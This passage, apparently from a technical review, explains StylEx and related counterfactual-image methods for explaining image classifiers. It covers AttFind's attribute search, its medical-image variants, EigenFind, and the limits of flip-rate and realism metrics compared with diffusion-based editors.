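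Lang and colleagues also wanted classifiers that performed well enough to give them something meaningful to explain. They set an approximate threshold of 0.8 for the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Four of their eight classifiers fell below 0.8, including the haemoglobin classifier at 0.79 and the one for poor blood-sugar control, which was lowest at 0.70. StylEx can still run on a weak classifier because its losses don't compare the classifier's outputs with the true labels.

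### Attempts to repeat the training

Van de Geijn and colleagues could not obtain the original training code, which depended on Google's internal software. With the published weights for the age classifier, their rebuilt system found the same top attributes as the original. They had less success training a new system from scratch. To save time, they used 32×32-pixel images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, but 50,000 steps still took nine hours on one GPU.

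The training was unstable. The reconstruction loss would plateau and then suddenly drop, and in some runs it had not dropped by the end. Lang's team had also tried alternating between encoded photographs and random codes, using only the adversarial loss for the random codes. Van de Geijn and colleagues tried both versions, but only the one without random codes converged. They did not know which version Lang's team had used for the published results.

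In one of the successful runs by Van de Geijn and colleagues, the classifier labeled every image "8", so C(x) carried no information about the digit and the classifier loss had nothing to correct. The generator learned to redraw digits, but in effect it had trained without a classifier. The redrawn images alone do not make this obvious. The team ran out of time to test whether classifier-specific training improves StyleSpace, so their work supports the search method more than the training method.

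A second team rewrote the training code for its replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, and trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution. Their results supported the original claims, including that the attributes were distinct and enough to change predictions. The lower resolution and poorer image quality prevented a direct comparison with the original figures. The two replications suggest that other teams can train StylEx, but that getting it to work takes patience and a lot of computing.

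### Other ways to bring in the classifier

Rotem and Zaritsky also train a generator to preserve the classifier's score, but they build disentanglement into the training, where StylEx relies on StyleGAN2's tendency to separate attributes. In Rotem and Zaritsky (2024), *DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images*, the system has three parts and six losses:

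- Two losses train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it. They make the result realistic and similar to the original.
- One loss reduces the difference between the classifier's scores for the original and redrawn images.
- Three losses make the numbers in the code uncorrelated with one another, and tie some of them to the classifier's output.

Rotem and Zaritsky had earlier applied DISCOVER to a classifier that grades IVF embryos by their appearance and to one that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the 2024 paper they tested it on faces. For a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats, the three latent coordinates most correlated with the classifier's score appeared to control nose size, the muzzle, and face length. For one that distinguishes men from women, the top three appeared to control the cheeks and jawline, the eyebrows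 and hair, and the darkness of the eyes.

The images were greyscale and 64×64 pixels, so DISCOVER could not have found an attribute that depended on colour or very fine detail. "Darker eyes" could mean the iris, the lashes or make-up. Rotem and Zaritsky also ranked the code numbers by how strongly they correlated with the classifier's score across images. Like Wu and colleagues' θ, this ranking measures association, not the effect of an edit.

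*Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (2024) conditions the generator on the classifier's confidence instead of using a loss that compares two scores. The method runs a frozen classifier on real images and records the highest class probability for each, which is low when the classifier is unsure. The generator receives a class and one of these values along with its random code. The discriminator receives the class and value with the image, so it can learn to reject images that don't match them. The values given to the generator must follow the same distribution as those recorded from real images, or the discriminator could identify generated images from the values alone.

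After training, an auditor can keep the requested certainty low and vary the random code to produce a range of images that should confuse the classifier. Keeping the code fixed and varying the certainty shows what might make a particular image harder to classify. Unlike StylEx, which has to compute gradients through the classifier, this design needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would suit an auditor who can query the classifier but can't access its weights. However, changing the certainty can alter several attributes at once, and the auditor still has to run the classifier on the generated images to see whether they have the intended effect.

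Newer methods try to avoid training a generator for each classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) names this training as a main drawback of StylEx, and adds that StylEx finds a limited range of attributes. Its own method, DiffEx, uses text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that matches a written description. A broadly trained diffusion model can draw many more kinds of scene, but its training doesn't specifically target the small retinal deposits that one medical classifier depends on. It could therefore fail to reproduce them, which is the problem that training the generator with the classifier was meant to solve.

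The StyleGAN method of He and Gori, which leaves out the classifier, instead recovers fine detail by carrying edits from *w* into the channels of the generator's intermediate layers. This can preserve details that a short code loses, but it cannot prioritize those that a given classifier uses.

### Suitable images, data and computing

StylEx works best in what Lang and colleagues call structured, closed domains, where every image shows the same subject in much the same way. Chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of the front of the eye qualify because clinics take them by a standard procedure. Lang and colleagues warn that StyleGAN can perform poorly on ordinary clinical photographs of skin, which vary in background, lighting, distance and camera angle. *Explaining in Diffusion* similarly describes StylEx as suited to single subjects, such as a face, an animal or a leaf, but not to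 whole scenes.

The reconstruction losses help to explain why. They train the generator to reproduce everything in the photograph, including bedsheets, jewellery and shadows, and the 512 numbers in w have to encode all of it. The more the surroundings vary, the less capacity w has left for the lesion. Cropping the images closely would help, but it would also remove any shortcut in the background, which an auditor may need to find.

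The medical study used these datasets:

| Images | Source | Number of images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Los Angeles | 151,267 | 49,025 |
| Retina | United Kingdom | 119,092 | 62,631 |
| Chest X-rays, for abnormality | India and the United States | 282,604 | 228,108 |
| Chest X-rays, for race | Boston | 162,639 | 47,621 |

Some conditions were rare in the training set. Of the 26,289 cases with a haemoglobin label, only 2,001 had low haemoglobin. Cataracts were rarer still, at 2,798 of 62,213 cases. With so few positive cases, a generator trained on images alone could easily fail to capture the features that distinguish them.

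No one has established a minimum amount of training data. The 2021 face models used a collection of 70,000 photographs, while the cat and dog model used one with only about 5,000 images of each animal. A domain with little variation and large, obvious attributes presumably needs fewer images than one in which the classifier relies on small details. Lang and colleagues say that the data and computing required limit how many projects can use the method.

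A generator trained around one classifier learns to preserve that classifier's scores, but it may not preserve another's. An auditor who wants to compare two classifiers, or to check whether retraining has removed a shortcut, may therefore need to train a second generator. With the medical study's settings, this would take another eight days on four chips.

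## Searching for the coordinates that move the classifier

A trained StylEx generator has thousands of style coordinates, and training does not show which ones affect the classifier. *Explaining in Style* finds them with a search called AttFind, which edits each coordinate in a set of images and records how the classifier's score changes. Unlike Wu and colleagues' search, AttFind needs no labelled attributes.

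### AttFind step by step

AttFind handles one class at a time. For the class "dog", it starts with images that the classifier puts in some other class, because the aim is to find edits that move an image towards "dog". The user also chooses M, the number of coordinates to find, and a threshold t. The search then goes through these steps:

1. For each image x and each coordinate s not yet on the list, raise the coordinate (d = +1) and redraw the image, then lower it (d = −1) and redraw the image again.
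2. Run the classifier on each edited image x̃ and record the change in the "dog" logit: Δ[x, s, d] = C_dog(x̃) − C_dog(x).
3. For each coordinate and direction, average the changes over all the images.
4. If a coordinate has a positive average in both directions, set both averages to zero.
5. Add the coordinate with the largest average to the list, along with its direction.
6. Remove every image in which that edit raised the logit by more than t. These images count as explained.
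7. Repeat with the remaining images.

Step 4 rejects coordinates that raise the "dog" score when moved in either direction, because such edits have probably damaged the image. It can also reject a genuine finding. If a chest X-ray classifier gave higher "abnormal" scores to both very dark and very pale films, a coordinate for exposure would fail this check.

Step 6 makes the list more varied. Without it, the top coordinates might all work on the same easy images. But an image can count as "explained" even if its predicted class hasn't changed. With t = 2, AttFind removes an image whose "dog" logit rises from −6 to −3, although the classifier still assigns "dog" a very low probability.

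### A worked example

This invented table gives the change in the "dog" logit for four cat photographs and three coordinates. Here t is 1.5 and M is 3.

| | A up | A down | B up | B down | C up | C down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Image 2 | 2.6 | −1.8 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Image 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Image 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
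| Average of all four | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Average of images 3 and 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 |

In the first round, raising C has the largest average effect, but lowering C also has a positive average, so AttFind sets both averages to zero. It then selects "A up", which explains images 1 and 2.

The second round uses only images 3 and 4. Lowering C now reduces the score, so C passes the check, and AttFind selects "C up", which explains both images. B is never selected, even though it had a larger average than C after the first round's check, because it works mainly on images that A has already explained.

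Whether C returns depends on how one reads the paper. The printed algorithm sets the averages to zero only for the current round, but according to a footnote, an inconsistent coordinate "is discarded". If AttFind dropped C permanently, the second round would select "B up", which explains neither of the remaining images.

The printed algorithm also has a mistake in its stopping rule. According to the paper's text, the search ends when no images are left or when it has found M coordinates, so it should continue while the list is shorter than M *and* some images remain. The printed line has "or" instead of "and", and so does the conference version of *Explaining in Style*.

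In the example, the search should stop after two rounds because no images are left. The printed rule would start a third round, with no images to average over, because the list has only two of the three coordinates. If M were 1, the search should stop after selecting A, but the printed rule would keep it going because images 3 and 4 remain. With real data, a few images that no coordinate can explain would keep the loop running until it had listed every coordinate.

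### The search in working code

Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, adapted StylEx to chest X-rays. Their code, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), includes search functions based on the original StylEx release. The selection function stops when it has the requested number of coordinates, whether or not any images remain. It differs from the printed algorithm in other ways too:

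- It counts negative effects as zero before averaging.
- It adds up the effects of all the selected edits on each image, and ignores the image once the total reaches 0.2.
- It does not check whether a coordinate raises the score in both directions. A separate function can exclude images that respond strongly to a very large number of edits.

On the invented table, this function would select "C up" first. A list of top attributes therefore depends on both the classifier and the version of the search.

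*Explaining in Style* does not state how far each coordinate is shifted. The code finds the coordinate's lowest and highest values over a sample of images, then shifts it by a set multiple of the distance from its current value to one of these extremes. In Atad and colleagues' script the multiple is 2.5. If a coordinate ranges from −1 to 3 and an image has the value 1, the upward shift is 2.5 × (3 − 1) = 5, which takes it to 6, twice the sample's highest value. If the value were already 3, the upward shift would be zero. Large shifts make weak effects easier to detect, but also make it more likely that the classifier is responding to an unrealistic picture.

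### Explaining a single image

AttFind's list describes a class. To explain one image, *Explaining in Style* offers two ways of choosing from that list.

*Independent selection* tries each attribute on the image separately and returns the few with the largest effects. The paper uses it on a face that a classifier of perceived age had labelled "old". Five attributes each changed the output considerably, and they were not the ones with the largest average effect across many faces. When Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated this with their rebuilt system, the top five for one face were adding glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. This list includes neck coverage and a receding hairline, which are not among the top attributes for the classifier as a whole, and omits the top two overall, skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness.

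*Subset selection* looks for a set of attributes that together change the prediction. It applies the attribute with the largest effect, then tests the remaining ones on the edited image and adds the best. It repeats this until the predicted class changes. Ten attributes have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, but this greedy search tests at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 edits.

The example for subset selection is a leaf that the classifier labelled "sick". Each of the three selected attributes changed the probability only slightly, but together they changed the prediction to "healthy". The effects on the logit were larger than the probabilities suggest. Suppose the leaf starts with a "healthy" logit of −4 and each edit adds 1.5:

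| Edits applied | Logit | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 2% |
| One | −2.5 | 8% |
| Two | −1.0 | 27% |
| Three | 0.5 | 62% |

The third edit appears to have most of the effect when measured by probability, although all three contribute equally to the logit. AttFind ranks coordinates by logits, so it would rank the three edits equally. An auditor who reports only probabilities could overstate the importance of the third attribute.

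### Attributes for animals, leaves and faces

The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the top attributes for each classifier in order, with names chosen by the researchers:

| Classifier | Top attributes |
|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Open mouth; dropped or pointed ears; eye circumference; eye shape |
| Healthy or sick leaf | Base leaf colour; rotten tip; spots; blight on the lower leaf |
| Perceived gender | Stubble; moustache; lipstick; eyebrow thickness; nose width; eye make-up; fringe; raised eyebrows |
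| Perceived age | Skin pigmentation; eyebrow thickness; glasses; dark or white hair; thickness and position of lips; fringe; eye make-up; dark or white facial hair |
| Brewer's blackbird, among 200 bird species | Black belly; black upperparts; solid wing pattern |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher, among the same 200 | Grey head; grey belly and breast; yellow upperparts |

For the bird classifier, AttFind takes one species as the target and starts from images the classifier assigns to other species. The attributes it found for birds match plumage features in the dataset's catalogue, and those it found for leaves match known signs of disease. These matches are reassuring because the search had no access to the catalogue or the list of disease signs.

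Some of the other attributes have little to do with the category itself. Both cats and dogs can open their mouths, so the top attribute in the first row probably reflects how people photograph the two animals, perhaps because dogs pant. A classifier that uses glasses and eye make-up to judge age is relying on habits that vary between groups of people. All these classifiers were at least 95% accurate on their test images, so one could not detect this reliance from accuracy alone.

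The names in the table also omit the direction of each edit, which AttFind records. "Grey belly and breast" is an odd sign of a yellow-bellied bird, and the name doesn't indicate whether adding or removing grey raises the classifier's score for that bird.

When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the search on 250 faces, they found the same top attributes for perceived age as the original study, but some of the probabilities differed. For one face in the glasses example, the original paper reports a probability of 17%, but both the rebuilt classifier and the one in the original team's notebook gave 39%.

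### The search on medical images

Lang and colleagues changed the search for their eye photographs and chest X-rays. Their generators have 5,952 style coordinates. They discarded the first 2,048, which belong to the earliest layers, because these tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They then tested the remaining 3,904 on 1,000 images, 500 from each class:

1. Measure each coordinate's standard deviation over the images.
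2. Raise and lower the coordinate by four standard deviations in every image.
3. For each class, find the percentage of images in which the predicted probability changes by more than 0.15.
4. Keep the coordinate if this percentage is above X for both classes, or above 2X for at least one.
5. Drop the coordinate unless its effects are consistent. If raising it makes one class more probable, lowering it should make the other class more probable.

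X was usually about 10%. A coordinate that affects 12% of the images in one class and 11% in the other would pass, as would one that affects 22% and 3%. One that affects 15% and 5% would fail.

Counting images favours attributes that matter in many of them, whereas AttFind's average can also be high when an attribute has a very large effect in a few. A shortcut that the classifier uses only rarely could therefore fail the medical test. For example, an edit that affects only the 5% of chest X-rays that show a certain device will not reach 10% in either class, however strong its effect.

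Using probabilities also gives less weight to confident predictions. A change of 15 percentage points requires a logit change of 0.6 when the prediction goes from 50% to 65%, but 2.3 when it goes from 98% to 83%.

Discarding the early layers removes many bad edits, but it makes the search more likely to miss features that those layers control. In face generators, they control pose and overall shape, and Wu and colleagues found coordinates for glasses there. In chest X-ray generators, they might control how the patient is positioned, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Later layers could still reveal part of such an effect.

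Lang and colleagues adjusted X by hand for each classifier, aiming to keep about ten attributes. The number that passed was in fact between three and nine:

| Images | Classifier | Attributes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Poor blood-sugar control | 3 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 5 |
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 4 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 4 |
| Retina | Smoking | 3 |
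| Retina | Sex | 6 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | 8 |
| Chest X-ray | Race | 9 |

These counts do not measure how many features each classifier uses, since more coordinates would have passed with a lower X. Because X was set by hand, passing it does not establish statistical significance either. The medical search does not remove images once they are explained, so several coordinates can show much the same change. Lang and colleagues give this redundancy as one reason for leaving some attributes out of the expert review.

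The researchers selected coordinates by their effect on the main prediction, then measured how the same edits changed the classifier's predictions of sex and age. They selected the eyeliner coordinate because it affected predicted haemoglobin, and found its effect on predicted sex in the second measurement.

### The cost of editing everything

Raising and lowering each of 3,904 coordinates in 1,000 images produces 3,904 × 2 × 1,000 = 7,808,000 edited images. Each has to pass through the generator and the classifier. At an illustrative speed of 100 images per second, this would take about 22 hours.

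AttFind as printed would repeat the edits in every round. This is unnecessary because an edit's effect on one image does not depend on which other images are still in the set. A program can record all the effects once and then run the selection on the stored numbers, as Atad and colleagues' code does. Even so, van de Geijn and colleagues needed about a minute per image for images of only 32×32 pixels.

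Atad and colleagues designed *EigenFind*, a search that takes less computation because it tests a few directions in *w* instead of thousands of style coordinates. Stacking the affine maps of all the main layers gives a matrix A, and a step v in *w* changes the style values by Av. The first direction, v₁, is the step of length 1 that makes Av as long as possible. Each later direction does the same among steps at right angles to all the earlier ones.

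EigenFind moves each image's code by a fixed distance along each direction, forwards and backwards, and ranks the directions by their average effect on the logit. It then applies the best direction to all the images, sets aside those whose predicted class changes, and tries the next direction on the rest. Unlike AttFind, it does not recalculate the averages after removing images.

Atad and colleagues trained a separate StylEx model for each of three conditions and compared the searches on 600 images per condition. AttFind had 3,040 coordinates to test. They report using the top eight directions for EigenFind, but the code tests 20 by default and keeps the best eight. The results include directions numbered 12, 15, 17 and 18, so the search must have gone beyond the first eight.

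| | AttFind | EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), predictions changed | 94% | 94% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), predictions changed | 96% | 95% |
| Fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), predictions changed | 94% | 91% |
| Search time | 12 hours | 5 minutes |

EigenFind was 144 times as fast as AttFind and changed nearly as many predictions. The comparison may slightly favor EigenFind because, for real X-rays, it compares the edited image's score with the original X-ray's. If reconstructing an X-ray was enough to change its predicted class, EigenFind would count that change as an effect of the edit. The AttFind code avoids this problem by comparing each edited image with its unedited reconstruction.

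The faster search also makes less specific edits. One step in *w* changes many style values, so several attributes can change together. EigenFind chooses its candidate directions by how much they change the style values, without using the classifier, so it might miss a small sign that strongly affects the classifier.

The radiologists' evaluation shows this mixing. Radiologists at the team's hospital first listed the main features and possible secondary findings of each condition. The researchers then took ten X-rays classified as healthy and moved each along the three most influential directions for the condition. The radiologists recorded which of the listed features appeared. Most of the main features did, but every direction produced at least two features, and one direction for pleural effusion produced five. The edits evidently resembled disease but did not isolate what the classifier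 was responding to.

The study was also small and did not include randomly chosen directions for comparison. Radiologists who know which features to look for may find some of them in any altered X-ray.

In one enlarged-heart example, the edited image contained a pacemaker that was not in the original. Atad and colleagues describe this as the model learning to associate heart disease with a relevant indicator. For an audit, the pacemaker is a likely shortcut, because it shows that a patient has been treated for a heart problem, but the heart may be of normal size. Testing whether the classifier uses the pacemaker would require adding or removing it while keeping the heart the same size, which EigenFind's edits do not guarantee.

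### Attributes that act together

AttFind's one-at-a-time edits can miss attributes that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives a high score for disease only when an image shows both pale skin and narrow vessels. In an image with neither, adding either sign alone doesn't change the score, so both look irrelevant. Greedy subset selection would not help, because it also starts with a single edit that has an effect.

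The reverse can happen when either sign is enough. If a retinal photograph shows two kinds of deposit and the classifier needs only one, removing either leaves the score high. Here is how the two cases look with logits:

| | Start | Change the first sign | Change the second sign | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs needed, neither present | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Either sign enough, both present | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

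Averaging over images can hide an effect that depends on something the search does not edit, such as the sex of the person in the photograph. If thicker eyebrows raised a score by 2 for women and lowered it by 2 for men, the average over equal numbers would be zero. The search could then leave the coordinate off its list even though it strongly affects every image. Running the search separately for each group would reveal the effect, but the auditor would have to think of the right groups in advance.

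Testing every pair of coordinates is impractical. The 3,904 coordinates in the medical search form about 7.6 million pairs, and each pair has four combinations of directions. With 1,000 images, that makes 30 billion edits, or almost ten years at 100 images per second. An auditor could test all pairs among the top 50 coordinates with 4.9 million edits, fewer than the original search required. This would show how the known attributes combine, but it would miss pairs whose coordinates have no effect alone, because neither coordinate would be in the top 50.

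## Measuring how much the attributes explain

AttFind's list is useful only if people can recognise what each coordinate changes and those changes account for much of the classifier's behaviour. *Explaining in Style* sets three tests. An attribute is *coherent* if it changes the same visible property in every image, so a coordinate that dilates the pupils of some cats and shortens the ears of others would fail. Attributes are *distinct* if people can tell them apart. A set of attributes is *sufficient* if changing them together changes the predicted class of most images.

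### Recognising the attributes

The first user study tested coherence and distinctness together. Participants watched four short animations, each showing an attribute changing in an image. The two on the left showed the same attribute. On the right, one animation showed that attribute again and the other showed a different one, and participants had to pick the match. Guessing would be right half the time. The study used the top six coordinates from StylEx and the top six from Wu and colleagues' label-based search:

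| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' search | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 (±0.186) | 0.960 (±0.047) |
| Perceived age | 0.850 (±0.095) | 0.983 (±0.037) |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 0.910 (±0.081) | 0.916 (±0.068) |
| Cat or dog | 0.650 (±0.180) | 0.933 (±0.050) |

StylEx did much better on cats and dogs, where people matched the other search's attributes only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. The two methods did almost equally well on leaves.

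Participants could have matched some animations just by where the movement was, since a change near the eyes is easy to tell from one near the mouth without knowing what happened to the eyes. The second study was harder in this respect because a different group saw four animations of a single coordinate and had to describe the most prominent change in one to four words. It covered only the faces and the cats and dogs, because lay people have words for what changes in them.

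Everyone used the word "glasses" for one of the perceived-age coordinates. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions had a word in common, and only two coordinates had the same most common word. Fewer than half the coordinates found by Wu and colleagues' search had a word that everyone used.

An entangled coordinate, such as one that always changed the eyeliner and lashes together, could still pass both studies. People would match its animations correctly, and they might all write "eyeliner" because the question asked for only the most prominent change.

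Both replication teams also ran user studies. Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the two original studies and concluded that people could interpret the attributes. The second team, in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, tested 54 people with its own models and found that participants could identify the attributes "to a certain degree".

### Changing the prediction with ten edits

To test sufficiency, *Explaining in Style* changes up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and reports the *flip rate*, the share of images whose predicted class changes. It compares the full method with two reduced versions. One runs AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. The other also uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 but replaces AttFind with Wu and colleagues' search.

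| Classifier | Ordinary generator, Wu and colleagues' search | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Classifier-specific generator, AttFind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased or healthy retina | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

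For faces, almost all the improvement comes from the search. Classifier-specific training adds less than one percentage point, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. For retinas, the search gives no improvement until the generator has learned to produce images showing the disease. For leaves, the search adds 44 points and the training adds 33.

The 48-point gain from training for wild cats is harder to explain than the gain for retinas. The usual explanation, that ordinary training misses small local details, may also apply to wild cats, for which StylEx found attributes such as spots and the black "tear mark" on the face. But an ordinary generator would presumably need to draw spots to make a convincing leopard.

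The table omits a fourth combination, Wu and colleagues' search in a classifier-specific generator, so we can't tell how much AttFind contributes once the generator has the right details. For retinas, their simpler search might have worked too.

The leaf results also show that attributes can be easy for people to recognise but have little effect on the classifier's predictions. People matched the attributes from Wu and colleagues' search 91% of the time, but changing them flipped only 14.6% of the predictions.

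The full method has its lowest flip rate on cats and dogs. *Explaining in Style* attributes this to the large visual differences between the two animals, and reports that changing 40 attributes raises the rate to 94%. Forty attributes is a lot for an explanation that is meant to be simple, and changing that many may also damage the images. The second replication team measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features across two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. FID got worse as the team edited more attributes.

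### What a high flip rate does not show

A flip rate depends on how far the edits go. Suppose an attribute adds 0.4 to a logit for each standard deviation by which it increases, and a photograph starts with a logit of −1.5:

| Size of the edit | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 18% |
| One standard deviation | −1.1 | 25% |
| Four standard deviations | 0.1 | 52% |

The largest edit flips the prediction, but very few real photographs would differ that much from the average. Within its normal range, the attribute has only a modest effect. An auditor could limit each edit to the range found in real photographs and report the flip rate for several sizes of edit, then use unedited images to test whether the attribute matters in practice.

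The flip rate also depends on the starting score. An image with a 51% probability needs only a slight change in its logit to flip, while one at 99% needs a change of about 4.6. Two classifiers could therefore rely equally on the same attribute but have different flip rates because one is more confident.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's score can have small, local irregularities even among realistic images. A realistic edit that exploits one of them may flip a prediction without revealing anything about how the classifier behaves in general. To avoid this, their method searches for edits with a smoother copy of the classifier, trained to imitate the original.

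*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) checks for adversarial edits by slightly blurring each counterfactual image and running the classifier again. If the classifier's prediction changed because of a faint pattern, the blur should undo the change. For one GAN-based method, ExpGAN, the share of edited handwritten digits classified as the target class fell from 100% to 61% after blurring.

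This blur test might reject a legitimate edit, because blurring could erase a tiny retinal deposit that the classifier is right to use. It can also accept adversarial edits. Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of their method's smallest edits to clothing images as adversarial examples, yet 99% of these edits passed the test.

The face results are some evidence that StylEx's large edits don't flip predictions simply by damaging the image. If they did, editing almost any ten coordinates should have worked. In the same ordinary generator, editing the coordinates found by Wu and colleagues' search flipped 14.3% of the perceived-gender predictions, while editing those found by AttFind flipped 82.7%. Assuming the edits were of similar size, most of this gap came from the choice of coordinates.

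### How researchers score newer editors

Most recent work on counterfactual images uses diffusion models or *flow-matching* models, which learn a direction of movement at each point on the way from random noise to a realistic image. Researchers usually score these editors on validity, closeness and realism. *DocVCE* (2025), for example, uses all three for edited pictures of documents. *CounterFlow* (2026) adds computing cost as a fourth. Each of the three main scores can be high for an edit that explains nothing:

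| Property | Common measures | How a useless edit can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: the classifier gives the requested class | Flip rate; average confidence in the new class | Add an adversarial pattern |
| Closeness: the image stays similar to the original | Pixel differences; LPIPS | Change almost nothing |
| Realism: the edited images resemble real ones | FID; variants of FID | Return the original photograph |

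Chowdhury and colleagues found that closeness and realism scores tended to rank methods in the same order, and that methods with high validity usually did worse on both. On handwritten digits, REVISE had the smallest pixel differences and the best FID of any method tested, but only 2% of its images reached the target class.

StylEx's sufficiency test is a form of validity. None of the three scores corresponds to coherence or distinctness, because most newer editors make a separate edit for each image and have no fixed list of attributes to recognise. Bender and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated too much on image quality and small changes. They consider a poor-quality image that clearly reveals a background shortcut more valuable than a beautiful one that does not. They propose judging explanations by fidelity, understandability and "sufficiency", but they use "sufficiency"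 to mean offering several different counterfactuals for each image, which is closer to what *Explaining in Style* calls distinctness.

The flip rate also depends on which classifier scores the edited images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) measures it with an external classifier, which tests whether the requested attribute really appears. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of galaxies to change the prediction of a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, then ran a stronger classifier on the results. The weak classifier gave the requested class for 98% of the images and the stronger one for only 47%. After further steps that pushed the images deeper into the new class, the figures were 96% and 82%.

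Cao and colleagues call the second set "reliable". Adding those images to the training data improved the weak classifier, while adding the first set made it worse. An auditor may still learn more from the first set, because an image that fools only the weak classifier can expose that classifier's mistakes.

### Why the flip rates are not comparable

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports flip rates of 99.6% for smiles and 100% for age on photographs of celebrities. The rate for StylEx was 93.9% for perceived age, but with a different classifier and under a stricter test, in which the attributes applied were chosen for their average effect over many images. CLEAR uses the classifier's gradients to steer each image towards the requested class, so a flip is the goal of the procedure and provides little evidence about any particular attribute.

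CLEAR compresses a photograph, adds some noise, and uses a flow model to remove the noise in 20 steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the new class, and CLEAR weakens the part of this push that opposes the flow model's direction. It uses existing models without further training, and took 1/58 as long as DiME, an earlier diffusion editor.

CLEAR also limits where the edits can appear. At each step it makes a Grad-CAM heatmap, selects the highest-scoring pixels (5% of the image for smiles and 12% for age), and keeps the largest connected patch plus a small margin. At the end it restores the original pixels everywhere outside the final patch. This keeps the finished image closer to the original, but the heatmap's weaknesses carry over to the explanation. For example, if the heatmap misses a shortcut in the background, the finished image can't show it.

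Even scores for the same editor vary between papers. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports a flip rate of 63% for the diffusion editor ACE on age in the celebrity photographs, while Zeng and colleagues report 95% for two versions of ACE on the same task. The gap is wider for DiME's score on COUT, which is −0.33 in one paper and 0.56 in the other. COUT runs from −1 to 1 and is high when pasting in just the most heavily edited pixels moves the classifier to the new class. Differences in classifiers or settings may explain these gaps, but the gaps are larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

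The choice of images also has a large effect. According to Zeng and colleagues, DiME flips 97% of predictions about smiles but none when turning chestnut horses into zebras or the reverse. StylEx's lower rate for cats and dogs than for faces may have a similar cause.

### Direct comparisons with StylEx

*Explaining in Diffusion* makes the most direct comparison. Its method, DiffEx, uses a vision-language model to produce a hierarchy of named attributes from sample images, such as "beard" with subtypes like "goatee". A text-guided editor adds each attribute to a set of images, and a search keeps the attributes that raise the classifier's average score most. The search then tests their subtypes and keeps only those that score higher than the broader attribute.

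DiffEx lists ten attributes for each kind of image, while StylEx lists three to eight. One useful addition is that a collar makes a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to answer "dog", which is not on StylEx's list. But the two lists describe different classifiers, so a longer one does not prove that the method is more thorough. The retinal lists are especially hard to compare because StylEx explained a classifier for one condition, macular oedema, while DiffEx explained a general model of retinal disease. Some of DiffEx's retinal "attributes", such as glaucoma, are also diagnoses.

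*Explaining in Diffusion* also asked 35 people to choose, from four options, the attribute that best explained an edited picture of a bird. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Attribute | Grad-CAM | StylEx | DiffEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 36% | 68% | 88% |
| Beak shape | 50% | 85% | 91% |
| Throat colour | 56% | 79% | 88% |
| Feather texture | 35% | 82% | 91% |
| Eye colour | 47% | 74% | 82% |
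| Beak colour | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| Head colour | 59% | 91% | 97% |
| Colour of the upperparts | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Average | 53% | 76.5% | 88.4% |

The test heavily favoured DiffEx, because participants saw the attribute's name with the DiffEx pictures but not with the StylEx ones. This reflects a real difference between the methods, since StylEx leaves the naming to people, but we can't tell from the 12-point gap whose edits were clearer. Five of the eight attributes, including the crest and eye colour, are also missing from the paper's own list of what StylEx found in birds, so it is unclear what the StylEx pictures for those attributes showed.

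In a separate study, 50 people rated DiffEx's edits from 1 to 5. The edits averaged 3.2 for both birds and faces on how well they kept other attributes unchanged, so entanglement remains a problem. DiffEx is also limited to attributes that the vision-language model lists. Its hierarchy for faces includes make-up, but a list written for medical photographs of the eye could easily leave out eyeliner.

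*LeapFactual* places StylEx among methods that train a generator with the classifier's output as an input, but does not test StylEx itself. Its experiment represents these methods with a small autoencoder for handwritten digits, which reached the requested class 94.2% of the time, against 98.7% for the LeapFactual method.

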